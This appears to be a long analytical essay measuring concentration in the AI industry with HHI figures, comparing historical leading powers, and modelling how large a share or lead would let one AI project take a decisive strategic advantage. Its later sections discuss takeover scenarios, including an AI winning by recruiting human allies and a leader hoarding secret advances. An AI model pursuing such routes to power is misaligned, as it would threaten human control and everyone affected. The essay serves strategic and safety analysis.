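| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. Inputs from the more concentrated parts are hard to replace, so a supplier refusing to sell is a greater danger than one raising its price. This fits the dependence of every leading developer on TSMC and ASML, but only the first row of the table describes shares of AI itself. ASML's score of 10,000 reflects a monopoly that lets it block the production of new chips, but ASML has no AI models of its own.

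A very different figure comes from Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a paper mainly about the price of tokens. Du finds that the index for selling the use of language models fell steadily:

| Period | HHI |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 |

Over those three years, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the combined share of the four largest firms (CR4) fell from about 95% to 81%. OpenAI's decline alone would have cut the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 3,069 points (65² − 34²), but its rivals' growth added back about 600.

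The data behind these shares are much weaker than the precision of the index suggests. Du had no sales volume figures and acknowledges estimating market shares from proxies, but doesn't list the shares or explain the proxies. The paper's OpenRouter data are prices, not quantities. Some simple sets of shares reproduce the results. Five firms with 65%, 12%, 10%, 8% and 5% give an HHI of exactly 4,558 and a CR4 of 95%. Six firms with 34%, 18%, 16%, 13%, 10% and 9% give an HHI of exactly 2,086 and a CR4 of 81%. Other combinations might fit too, but these matches suggest that Du used round estimates for a few companies and treated them as the whole market. The downward trend is plausible, since OpenAI had few serious competitors in early 2023, but the individual values shouldn't be relied on heavily.

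### Why the two estimates differ

Du's index for early 2026 is 937 points higher than Akimitsu's for July. The market probably didn't change that much in four months, because by Du's figures the index had fallen only about 200 points in the previous year.

Most of the gap comes from the largest company's share. In Du's estimate that share is 34%, which contributes 1,156 points, more than Akimitsu's entire index. In Akimitsu's, the largest developer on OpenRouter has 19%, which contributes 361 points. The difference between these two contributions accounts for about 800 of the 937 points. All the other companies together contribute similar amounts, 930 points in Du's estimate and about 790 in Akimitsu's.

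The disagreement is therefore about whether any developer has a third of the market, and the answer depends on whose use is counted. OpenRouter's data miss most of OpenAI's customers. Chinese developers account for 66% of OpenRouter's traffic, while Du gives DeepSeek a share of 13%. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of the use of downloadable models, partly because its figures are skewed towards models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

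The index is higher when calculated from revenue than in either paper. Run rates in autumn 2026 were $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI, with about $13 billion for the six leading Chinese developers together. If Google earned as much from Gemini as OpenAI earned in total, the index would be about 3,070, and Anthropic would have 42% of the market. If Google earned much less, the index would be above 4,000.

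Downloads give a much lower concentration index. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and listed the ten most popular publishers of models created in the year to August 2025. The top publisher had 16.4% of downloads and DeepSeek had 9.6%. The squares of the ten shares add up to about 460, and the publishers outside the top ten can add at most about 100.

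Even this result depends on who gets credit for each download. The top publisher, lmstudio-community, mostly repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Under the extreme assumption that all of its downloads were credited to DeepSeek, the index would rise by 2 × 16.4 × 9.6, or 315 points. Longpre and colleagues use both methods, crediting either the publisher or the developer of the original model.

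Changing the actor from a company to a country has the largest effect on the index. By Akimitsu's count of frontier models, the index for countries was 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026, about ten times the index for companies. The 2026 figure is sensitive to small changes because it rests on only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give 5,539, and moving two models from the first country to the second would lower it by about 600. In the same count, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in 2025 and American ones 68, although the United States had most of the compute and every model that had led Epoch's capability index.

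### When is a market "highly concentrated"?

Du calls the market in early 2026 "moderately concentrated", but by current American standards it is highly concentrated. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 sets the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

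Du's labels follow the 2010 guidelines, which called a market moderately concentrated between 1,500 and 2,500. Those guidelines applied the presumption only above 2,500, and only when a merger raised the index by more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 guidelines returned to the threshold for high concentration that the agencies used from 1982 to 2010. The agencies cited their experience since 2010 but didn't publish the evidence for the change. By the 2023 threshold, Du's market was highly concentrated for all three years.

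*Bittensor Protocol* also mistakenly uses the old bands. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), which measures concentration in cryptocurrency networks, reports results under both the old and new bands, and two of its figures change category between them.

The 2023 merger guidelines are still in use. Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* reports that the FTC's chairman rejected calls to restore the 2010 version and that the Justice Department followed. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats them as current in its third-quarter review. Brown's *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026) reports that an FTC lawyer said in January that they were helping the agency assess mergers involving AI.

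How the rules would treat a merger of two AI developers depends on how the market is defined. If OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the index for the five laboratories' compute would rise by about 1,100 points to 3,300, and the merger would be presumed illegal. If the market were all the world's compute, the same merger would add about 160 points. It would not be presumed illegal, because the index would stay far below 1,800 and the merged firm would have only 18% of the compute.

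Competition law also has thresholds for a single firm. American law uses the term "monopoly power", and European and British law use "dominance". Both mean roughly that a firm can raise prices or exclude rivals without losing much business. It is legal to hold such a position but not to abuse it.

| Law | Share of the market | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US, mergers | Above 30%, if the HHI rises by more than 100 | The agencies presume the merger is illegal |
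| US, mergers with suppliers or customers | Above 50% | The agencies treat the firm as having monopoly power |
| US, monopoly cases | 33%, 60–64% and 90% | Not enough, doubtful and enough, according to an appeals court's 1945 ruling against Alcoa |
| EU | 50% | The courts presume dominance, following the AKZO judgment of 1991 |
| EU | Below 40% | The European Commission considers dominance unlikely |
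| UK | 50% and 40% | Much the same as in the EU |

The National Law Review describes the 50% rule in the American guidelines. American courts have mostly looked for a share well above half before finding monopoly power, so a firm can be dominant under EU law but not under American law. None of these thresholds decides a case on its own, since courts also consider how long the firm has held its share and how easily others could enter the market.

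OpenAI's 28% of the five laboratories' compute and Google's 25% of all AI chips are both below every threshold in the table. Anthropic's share of revenue might be above 40%, depending on how much Google earns from Gemini. But courts would give that share little weight unless it lasted, and OpenAI had the larger revenue not long before.

### Why the HHI is a poor measure of locality

If two firms each have half of a market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2 × 50² = 5,000. If one firm has 70% and thirty others have 1% each, the index is 70² + 30 × 1² = 4,930.

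| | Two equal firms | One with 70%, thirty with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 5,000 | 4,930 |
| CR4 | 100% | 73% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.67 |
| Leader's share | 50% | 70% |
| Leader's size relative to the runner-up | 1 | 70 |

If these were shares of AI labor, the second market would be close to a local takeoff, with one actor 70 times the size of any other. In the first, neither actor could get far without the other. Yet the first market is slightly more concentrated by HHI and much more concentrated by CR4.

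This happens because the HHI combines the size of the leader with the number of other firms, so the index alone only limits the leader's share to a range. If *H* is the index divided by 10,000, the leader's share is at least *H* and at most the square root of *H*. The lower bound holds because each firm's squared share is at most its share times the leader's share, and the shares add up to 1. The upper bound holds because the leader's squared share is part of the sum. An index of about 5,000 therefore allows a leader's share of 50% to 71%, Du's 2,086 allows 21% to 46%, and Akimitsu's 1,149 allows 11% to 34%.

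The Gini coefficient ranks the two markets sensibly but fails in other cases. If a thousand hobbyists with one chip each joined the two equal firms, the coefficient would jump from 0 to nearly 1, even though the balance between the two firms would not change. The coefficient is also low for the five laboratories, and would be even lower if they were exactly equal and controlled all the compute in the world.

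None of the three formulas accounts for alliances. Suppose the American government merged the five laboratories into a single project with 38% of the world's running compute. Their contribution to the world index would rise from 325 to 1,466, and if the other users were small, the total would still be below the line for a highly concentrated market. Most people would still call that project's position concentrated, especially if the rest of the world's compute were split among thousands of companies that couldn't cooperate.

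The index also depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on who holds them. It wouldn't change if Anthropic and OpenAI swapped shares, and it would be the same whether the leading firm had changed every month or never. An index of compute shares would also stay the same if better software made one firm's compute ten times as productive, because those shares measure only how much compute each firm has.

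The leader's share and its size relative to the runner-up are more useful for judging a takeoff than any of the three formulas, and they need no more data. Among the five laboratories, the leader has 28% and is 1.1 times the size of the runner-up. On OpenRouter, the leader has 19% and is at least 1.2 times the size of the next developer. Both are close races, as is the market with two equal firms, even though its HHI is nearly the same as that of the market with a 70% leader.

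## What shares and leads did past leading powers hold?

Britain made about 23% of the world's manufactured goods in 1880, near the height of its industrial lead. By 1900 the United States had overtaken it. Just after the Second World War the United States produced between a quarter and a half of the world's output, depending on the estimate, and for four years it was the only country with atomic bombs. Neither power came close to the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

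### Shares at the peak

Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of countries' shares of world manufacturing output at five dates from 1750 to 1900. Britain's share rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, then fell to 18.5% in 1900, when the United States had 23.6%.

The Maddison Project's historical GDP estimates, the usual source for postwar American output, put the United States at about 27% of world output in 1950. The often repeated "half" usually refers to manufacturing alone, or to 1945, when Germany, Japan and much of the Soviet Union were in ruins. The share also depends on the prices used. *The Shifting Weight of Nations*, an online data essay, treats a country's share of world GDP as the product of its share of world population, its price level and its relative productivity. The Maddison estimates remove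 differences in price level, whereas market exchange rates leave them in and make rich countries look larger.

Political scientists who study wars often use the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. The United States peaked at about 38% in 1945. The index gives steel the same weight as military spending, and by the 2000s it ranked China above the United States, although American forces were much stronger.

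Among firms, the standard example is Standard Oil, which refined about 90% of American oil around 1880.

| Leader | Share at the peak | Main dispute | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% of world manufacturing, 1880 | Records are thin, especially for Asia | 18.5% in 1900 |
| United States | About 27% of world output, 1950 | Others say half | About 22% in 1973 |
| United States | About 38% on the capability index, 1945 | The six parts count equally | Below China by the 2000s |
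| Standard Oil | About 90% of American refining, around 1880 | The market is one country and one industry | About 64% in 1911 |

Britain's share of world manufacturing in 1880 was only 1.6 times that of the runner-up, the United States. Adding South Asia, which Britain ruled, raises the British share only to 25.7%. If countries count as the actors, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for world manufacturing in 1880 was a little over 1,100, almost the same as Akimitsu's figure for AI developers on OpenRouter. No country in the table produced more than all the others combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats reaching that level of output as a possible route to dominance for the country that leads in AI.

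Britain's share of manufacturing can't explain how it came to dominate India. When the conquest began in the 1750s, Britain made about 2% of the world's manufactured goods and South Asia made almost 25%. By 1880 Britain had a far larger share but could not dictate terms to Germany or the United States. Similarly, the United States had the largest share on every measure in 1945 but could not keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe.

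Standard Oil had by far the largest share, which gave it power over prices, railways and rivals. But it remained subject to American law, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. By then its share had already fallen by about a quarter, partly because other companies had found oil in new places.

### How Britain's lead eroded

Bairoch also estimated manufacturing output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which reprints the series, warns that the data are "far from perfect". They are good enough to measure Britain's lead in years. The United States was at 38 in 1880, a level Britain had reached around 1840 if it grew steadily between Bairoch's dates, so Britain's lead was about 40 years.

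| Year | Britain | United States | Britain's lead in years | Britain's level divided by America's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 25 | 14 | 47 | 1.8 |
| 1860 | 64 | 21 | 43 | 3.0 |
| 1880 | 87 | 38 | 40 | 2.3 |
| 1900 | 100 | 69 | 36 | 1.4 |
| 1913 | 115 | 126 | None | 0.9 |

Measured in years, Britain's lead shrank slowly for seventy years and then disappeared in thirteen. The last column shows the decline much earlier, with Britain's advantage halving between 1860 and 1900. Because Britain's growth was slowing, its 36-year lead in 1900 was a much smaller advantage than its 43-year lead in 1860. An AI developer's advantage could shrink in the same way if its rivals stay four months behind while its own progress slows.

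Britain also did not dominate the United States, despite its long lead. Kokotajlo has claimed that one power could have beaten the whole world of thirty years earlier, but Britain's lead of about forty years over the Americans was only in output per person. Americans could buy or copy British machines, so they were not fighting or trading with forty-year-old technology.

When the United States overtook Britain depends on the measure. In 1900 the United States made more goods in total because it had nearly twice as many people, while Britain still made more per person. Output per industrial worker was already 50% higher in the United States than in Britain in 1870 and twice as high by the First World War, according to Works in Progress' *The Decline and Fall of Britain*. Over the same period, British growth in income per person fell from about 2% a year to 0.84%.

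Economic historians disagree about how to interpret Britain's loss of its lead. *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes the American and German overtaking more to workers leaving farms and to gains in services than to any change in relative productivity within manufacturing. It also argues that other countries were bound to grow faster than Britain after 1870 because they were catching up. Crafts (2014) notes that Britain, as the leader during the Industrial Revolution, had only modest scope to import technology from the rest of the world. Once it had fallen behind, it could borrow technology from other countries.

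Industry spread among Britain's neighbours within a few decades, but it spread much more slowly outside Europe and North America and took more than a century to reach most of the world. Bénétrix and his co-authors found that rapid industrialization in poorer countries had roots in the late nineteenth century but peaked only between 1950 and 1973.

### Hanson's argument from earlier transitions

Hanson argued in *History of Transition Inequality*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, that first movers have gained less with each great acceleration in growth. He measured the gains mostly by descendants. A tiny lineage of multicellular organisms came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, and a few thousand early humans were the ancestors of everyone alive. The gains from farming were less concentrated. Invading farmers supplied about 20% to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa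 and Bali, because the locals learned to farm quickly enough to survive.

To estimate the gain from industry, Hanson started from Western Europe's 18% of the world's population in 1500. He thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from those Europeans, so he put their gain at less than 2.5-fold. (The ratio is closer to 2.8, but this doesn't affect his argument.) He acknowledged that they had gained more in GDP.

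The next day, in Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity*, he suggested three reasons for the pattern:

- Each new growth mode doubles output in fewer generations. If the first movers' head start lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time, they have fewer generations in which to multiply.
- People have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its inventors displacing everyone else.
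- Groups that depend on one another find it harder to displace one another than groups that don't.

He concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world."

The British case was his evidence for the third reason. He argued that the unit of the Industrial Revolution was Western Europe, so Britain gained little relative to its neighbours while the region gained a lot relative to outsiders. Bairoch's figures for manufacturing per person make it possible to check this:

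| | 1750 | 1860 | 1913 | Growth, 1750–1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 64 | 115 | 11.5 times |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 | 10.6 times |
| Belgium | 9 | 28 | 88 | 9.8 times |
| France | 9 | 20 | 59 | 6.6 times |
| China | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 times |
| India | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 times |

Over the whole period Hanson is about right. Germany and Belgium grew almost as much as Britain, while China and India lost most of the industry they had. But Britain pulled well ahead of its neighbours first. In 1860 it was more than twice as industrialized per person as Belgium and more than four times as industrialized as Germany, and its share of Europe's manufacturing had risen from 8% in 1750 to 37%. Its neighbours took another half-century to catch up. For judging a takeoff, the peak lead matters more than the final result, because a leader could use its advantage while it lasts.

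Overcoming Bias' *Britain Was Too Small* quotes an estimate that British incomes per person rose 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, but would have risen only 5% without foreign markets. This supports Hanson's point about interdependence. But according to the same passage, British military power opened many of those markets, so Britain's dependence on them didn't give its trading partners much protection. South Asia's share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5% to 1.7% between 1750 and 1900.

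Counting descendants also misses most of industry's effect. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that farming and industry spread as ideas, so there was no reason to expect the inventors' genes to benefit. Another thought the relevant inequality was in power. By Bairoch's index, the average Briton manufactured 1.4 times as much as the average Indian in 1750 and more than 40 times as much in 1913.

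Hanson's three reasons apply unevenly to AI. A "generation" could mean the few months between one model and the next or the few minutes needed to start another copy, and the two meanings lead to opposite conclusions about how far a leader could multiply before others caught up. The second reason depends on leaks. The best downloadable models have stayed only about four months behind developers' best models, even though developers keep those on their own servers, which one reader argued should make AI easier to keep secret than farming or factories.

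### Leads in technology races

Bostrom looked at past races, including those for nuclear bombs and spaceflight, in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. As KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarizes it, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Four well-known Cold War races fall in or near that range:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
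| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

The US lead over the Soviet Union on the hydrogen bomb drops to nine months if a simpler Soviet device from August 1953 counts. Measuring a lead in AI has the same problem, because someone has to decide when the follower has matched the leader.

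The American lead in atomic weapons would probably have been longer without help from inside the American project. Shulman (2011) dates the first nuclear tests to 1945 for the United States, 1949 for the Soviet Union, 1952 for Britain, 1960 for France and 1964 for China. It notes that Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and that Britain had formally taken part in it. France and China were 15 and 19 years behind the United States. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman adds that many of the project's scientists sympathized with communism, and that the project kept its secrets better from Nazi Germany. The length of a lead can therefore depend on whether a project's staff are willing to share its secrets with the particular rival seeking them.

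American leaders could choose how to use their nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes serious discussion of building up the arsenal, threatening other countries with it and attacking if necessary. It is unclear whether this would have worked. One of KatjaGrace's commenters thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the few bombs it had. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry, and that American bombers would have had to get past its air defences. KatjaGrace noted that even if the plan had worked, it would have been hard for any small group inside the United States to take control; the scientists who built the bomb did not get to decide how to use it.

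The leading AI developer's advantage of about four months is about as long as the satellite gap and a twelfth of the atomic one. If AI made research ten times faster, though, four months would bring about 40 months of progress at the old pace, close to the Soviet lag on the bomb. Shulman argues that if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, gaps like those between the nuclear powers would let the leader secure a monopoly much more easily than the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly.

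### Small groups that won or lost

A large share isn't always necessary for conquest. In the sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post cited these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage and thought that two of them were unlikely to be a fluke. Others pointed out that diseases had weakened the empires and that many thousands of local rebels fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also win by finding human allies, for instance by advising one side in a war.

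The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are good evidence that a tiny group can defeat a far larger society if it can divide that society. They are weaker evidence that superior technology was enough, since nobody knows how the Spaniards would have done without the diseases or their allies. The Spaniards also had no other group a few months behind them with the same weapons.

People remember Cortés because he won, and a list of only winners makes small leads look more powerful than they were. Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to improve the tools used to improve computers. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years before they were in common use. This was close to the self-improving project that worried Yudkowsky, but it didn't take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the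 early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from many builders and users as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought the difference was that the output of Engelbart's team fed back only slowly into improving its own system.

### Firms, states and speed

Whether the history of industrialization points to a local or global AI takeoff depends on which past actors AI companies resemble. A reader of Overcoming Bias observed that no blacksmith used industry to take over the world, but some countries gained a significant advantage, and Europe more or less did take over the world. If AI companies are like blacksmiths, a few will get rich. If they are like countries, a group of them might dominate together while balancing one another. If they are like continents, one might pull away completely.

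In some respects companies are much weaker than states. Britain and the United States had armies, taxes and territory, while Anthropic rents most of its chips and can't stop its own government from regulating it. But firms can concentrate effort in ways countries rarely can. In the debate with Hanson, Shulman also argued that a government with software copies of human minds could go far beyond anything Britain achieved. It could choose to copy only people whose loyalty it had tested, then use the copies as researchers, police and soldiers. Empires have had to rely on people who might disobey, rebel or defect, which limited how much power any share of output gave them.

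These leaders all rose far more slowly than a leader would in a takeoff. Britain's share of world manufacturing doubled about every 32 years between 1750 and 1860. OpenAI's share of all the AI compute ever sold rose from about 6% to about 9% in 2025, and Britain's share would have taken about 20 years to grow by the same proportion. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum), Hanson estimates that the shift to industry made world output double about 60 times as fast as before, and he expected the next such transition to cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

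Britain's rivals had decades to build railways, train engineers and buy machines. If AI speeds up copying as much as invention, a leader's share might rise and fall much as Britain's did, but within a few years. If AI speeds up the leader while its rivals can still build chip factories and hire engineers only at the old pace, Britain's 23% share and the four-year US atomic monopoly are poor guides to how far ahead the leader could get.

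## How large a share or lead would make a takeoff local?

Nobody has found a share or lead that clearly separates a local takeoff from a global one. An actor that makes more than half of the world's AI advances would stay ahead even if all its rivals pooled theirs. A little over a third could be enough if the leader kept its advances secret while its rivals published half of theirs. If the rivals also kept secrets from one another, the leader would only have to make more advances than the runner-up.

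### Candidate thresholds

The obvious thresholds for a local takeoff are a share greater than half of the world total, greater than that of any likely coalition of rivals, or greater than a fixed multiple of the runner-up's, and a lead long enough to give one actor what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The table applies the three share thresholds to some invented cases and to Epoch AI's estimates for the five American laboratories. It uses a coalition of three rivals and a multiple of three, both chosen arbitrarily.

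| Shares | More than half? | More than any three rivals? | Three times the runner-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor with 55%, one with 45% | Yes | Yes | No |
| One with 40%, five with 12% | No | Yes | Yes |
| One with 5%, 190 with 0.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Five laboratories' compute, December 2025 | No | No | No |

A share of more than half is the safest test, because everyone else combined has less. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) suggested using it as an upper bound. An AI that controlled more than half of world output could probably conquer the rest with ordinary military force, without new weapons or exceptional persuasive ability. The share needed in practice could be much lower.

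Christiano used similar reasoning to argue that a single project is unlikely to get that far. In a guest note for KatjaGrace, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The leading developers are much bigger now. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion would have to grow about 1,500-fold to match what everyone else produces today.

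A commenter thought Christiano was asking too much, since a project might only need to defeat the armies of the northern hemisphere, or might steal wealth faster than the world could create it. Christiano replied that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. The break-up of Standard Oil supports him, at least for cases where the government is still much stronger than the firm.

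A majority of output may also be the wrong thing to measure, because the relative value of resources can change. Christiano pointed out that if AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%. He thought this was unlikely if people saw the change coming. The majority also has to be under one actor's control. KatjaGrace notes that copies of one AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people might control the copies.

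One possible threshold is a share larger than that of any likely coalition of rivals. This lies between the runner-up's share and half of the total, depending on which rivals would join forces. OpenAI had 28% of the five laboratories' compute at the end of 2025. Every pair of the other four had more combined, except Meta and SpaceXAI.

Likely coalitions are hard to predict. Kokotajlo observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could always defeat the most powerful one by working together, but usually don't try. He expected AI projects to form two or three blocs of roughly equal strength. He noted that a coalition that overtook the leader would be, in effect, another project that could win a decisive advantage.

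Requiring the leader to be **a multiple of the runner-up's size** takes data on only two actors, but this test fails when the field is fragmented. In the table's third case, the leader is ten times the size of any other actor, yet any eleven rivals together are bigger.

It's also unclear what the multiple should be. Kokotajlo suggested comparing countries with Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. Elo ratings measure the odds of winning, which is closer to what matters than a ratio of chips or income.

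A leader with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage could dominate the world but doesn't have to. If it did dominate, it could form a singleton, his term for a single decision-maker strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem.

A decisive strategic advantage is a stricter test than locality. If one company made nearly all the gains from AI but its government could still shut it down, the takeoff would be local and the company would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

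In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo thought that, since the Industrial Revolution, a power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. Christiano expected the AI transition to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the equivalent lead would be between 3.6 months and 3 years. The leading AI developer is at most about four months ahead, which would be enough only at the fastest of those speeds.

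The 30-year figure is doubtful. One reader argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the economy couldn't have supplied it. The same reader cited the American invasion of Afghanistan as a case where a lead of roughly 30 years still ended in political defeat. Another reader pointed out that Kokotajlo had based the figure on large countries. A project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's income would have to double in size about 16 times to reach half of it, so most of its work would be growing.

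The lead also has to be longer than the time rivals need to catch up by copying. Bostrom thought that a project with access to its rival's code might still take months to change its approach. A commenter objected that the project could simply run the code. Another answered that the code might be written for different computing resources, and that projects that are behind might take a while to accept that their own approach had lost.

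### Must the leader out-innovate everyone else?

People often told Kokotajlo that a single project could pull ahead of the world only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. By that standard, a local takeoff would require one project to produce more than half of all innovation.

He replied with a simple model. Each project makes advances and decides whether to publish them or keep them secret. A project can use its own secret advances and everything anyone has published.

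Suppose that in one year the world makes 100 advances. The leader makes 20 of them and the runner-up 15, and everyone publishes half. All projects can use the 50 published advances. The leader also has 10 secret ones, so it can use 60, while the runner-up has 7.5 and can use 57.5. The leader can use more advances than anyone else, although it made only a fifth of the total.

Now suppose the leader publishes nothing. It still has 60 advances, its own 20 plus the 40 that others published, but the runner-up has only 47.5. In this model, secrecy has no downside for the leader and increases its advantage from 2.5 advances to 12.5.

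Christiano objected that companies also trade their private innovations with one another. If the leader's rivals trade all of theirs, they have the 50 published innovations and 40 private ones, or 90 in total, far more than the leader's 60. Even if the leader published nothing, its rivals would still have 80.

The size the leader needs therefore depends on how much its rivals let it see. Suppose the rivals share everything with one another and publish a fraction *p* of it, while the leader publishes nothing. If the leader makes a fraction *L* of the world's advances, it can use *L* + *p*(1 − *L*), and its rivals can use 1 − *L*. The leader is ahead if:

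*L* > (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)

| Fraction of their advances the rivals publish | Share the leader needs to stay ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A quarter | 43% |
| Half | 33% |
| Three-quarters | 20% |
| 90% | 9% |

Kokotajlo's critics were right that the leader needs a majority if its rivals trade everything with one another and nothing reaches the leader. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to maintain, because a group including much of the world would have far more people who might leak or sell its secrets than a single company. Keeping the coalition's advances from the leader would take something like a worldwide embargo, and a coalition powerful enough to enforce one could shut the leader down.

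Christiano wasn't convinced that the leader would be better at spying than its rivals. He also thought the model left out the main cost of secrecy, lost income. A project needs chips, energy and other companies' products, and it pays for them by selling something. Once AI was creating a lot of value, projects that sold their technology would grow far faster than those that only used it themselves.

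Kokotajlo answered that AI projects could survive for years on investors' money. Google's parent company was then losing about a billion dollars a year on DeepMind. But he conceded that in a booming economy, whoever could afford a secret project one year might be poor the next compared with people who had been selling AI. He thought a government could still fund a single secret project by taxing the whole AI industry.

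A commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell AI services without revealing how it built them, as Google does with search. The leading developers have since done this, and Anthropic's revenue shows how well it can pay. But selling access still reveals some information about the models, because customers can train their own models on the answers. If Anthropic had stopped selling, its cash before the IPO would have paid for its compute for much less than the roughly five years Kokotajlo had in mind.

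Christiano also argued that AI progress depends more on compute, energy, data and other software than on a few brilliant people. A company can keep an idea secret, but it has to buy its chips, and owning more compute than everyone else combined would take a large fraction of the world's spending. Christiano thought only a coalition of states could have that much. He agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo required only that the leader have more compute than any other single project. So they disagreed less about states than about companies, and Kokotajlo thought a decisive advantage was more likely if a government was involved.

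### Kokotajlo's correction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says his 2019 argument contained a big mistake because he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in calendar time. A project's lead in ideas can grow even while its lead in time shrinks.

He compares two projects that publish nothing to identical cars speeding up on a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the first car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

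In the earlier example, if everyone publishes half of their advances, the leader gains 2.5 advances on the runner-up each year, so after four years it is 10 ahead. The runner-up gains 57.5 advances a year, so it would need about two months to make up those 10. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, it would need about six days, and the leader would need a lead of 100 advances to be two months ahead again.

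Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century. This is a strong reason to expect leads to shrink if most of the leader's progress comes from outside, as in the example, where the leader makes only 20 of the 60 advances it uses.

But a commenter suggested that a decisive advantage may depend on ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo thought this might be right. It would fit his assumption that the necessary lead gets shorter as progress speeds up.

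We can calculate how long the leader would need to build a lead equal to 30 years of the runner-up's progress at the old pace. The runner-up makes 15 of the 100 advances, and everyone except the leader publishes half of theirs.

| Leader's share of advances | Leader publishes | Yearly gain on the runner-up, old pace | Time needed at 10 times the pace | Time needed at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
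| 20% | Half | 2.5 | 69 years | 7 years |
| 20% | Nothing | 12.5 | 11 years | 14 months |
| 30% | Half | 7.5 | 23 years | 2 years |
| 30% | Nothing | 22.5 | 6 years | 7 months |

A leader with a 20% share that keeps publishing would almost certainly take too long to make the takeoff local, but one with 30% that publishes nothing could do so within a takeoff lasting several years. This roughly agrees with Kokotajlo's guess that, in a takeoff of that length, one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough.

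The table leaves out the possibility that having more ideas makes research faster, which would help the leader. It also leaves out theft and, most importantly, trade between rivals. If the others pooled their advances, they would have 70 a year and the leader would have 65, so a leader with 30% would never get ahead. The 30% figure is therefore reasonable only if the rivals don't pool their advances.

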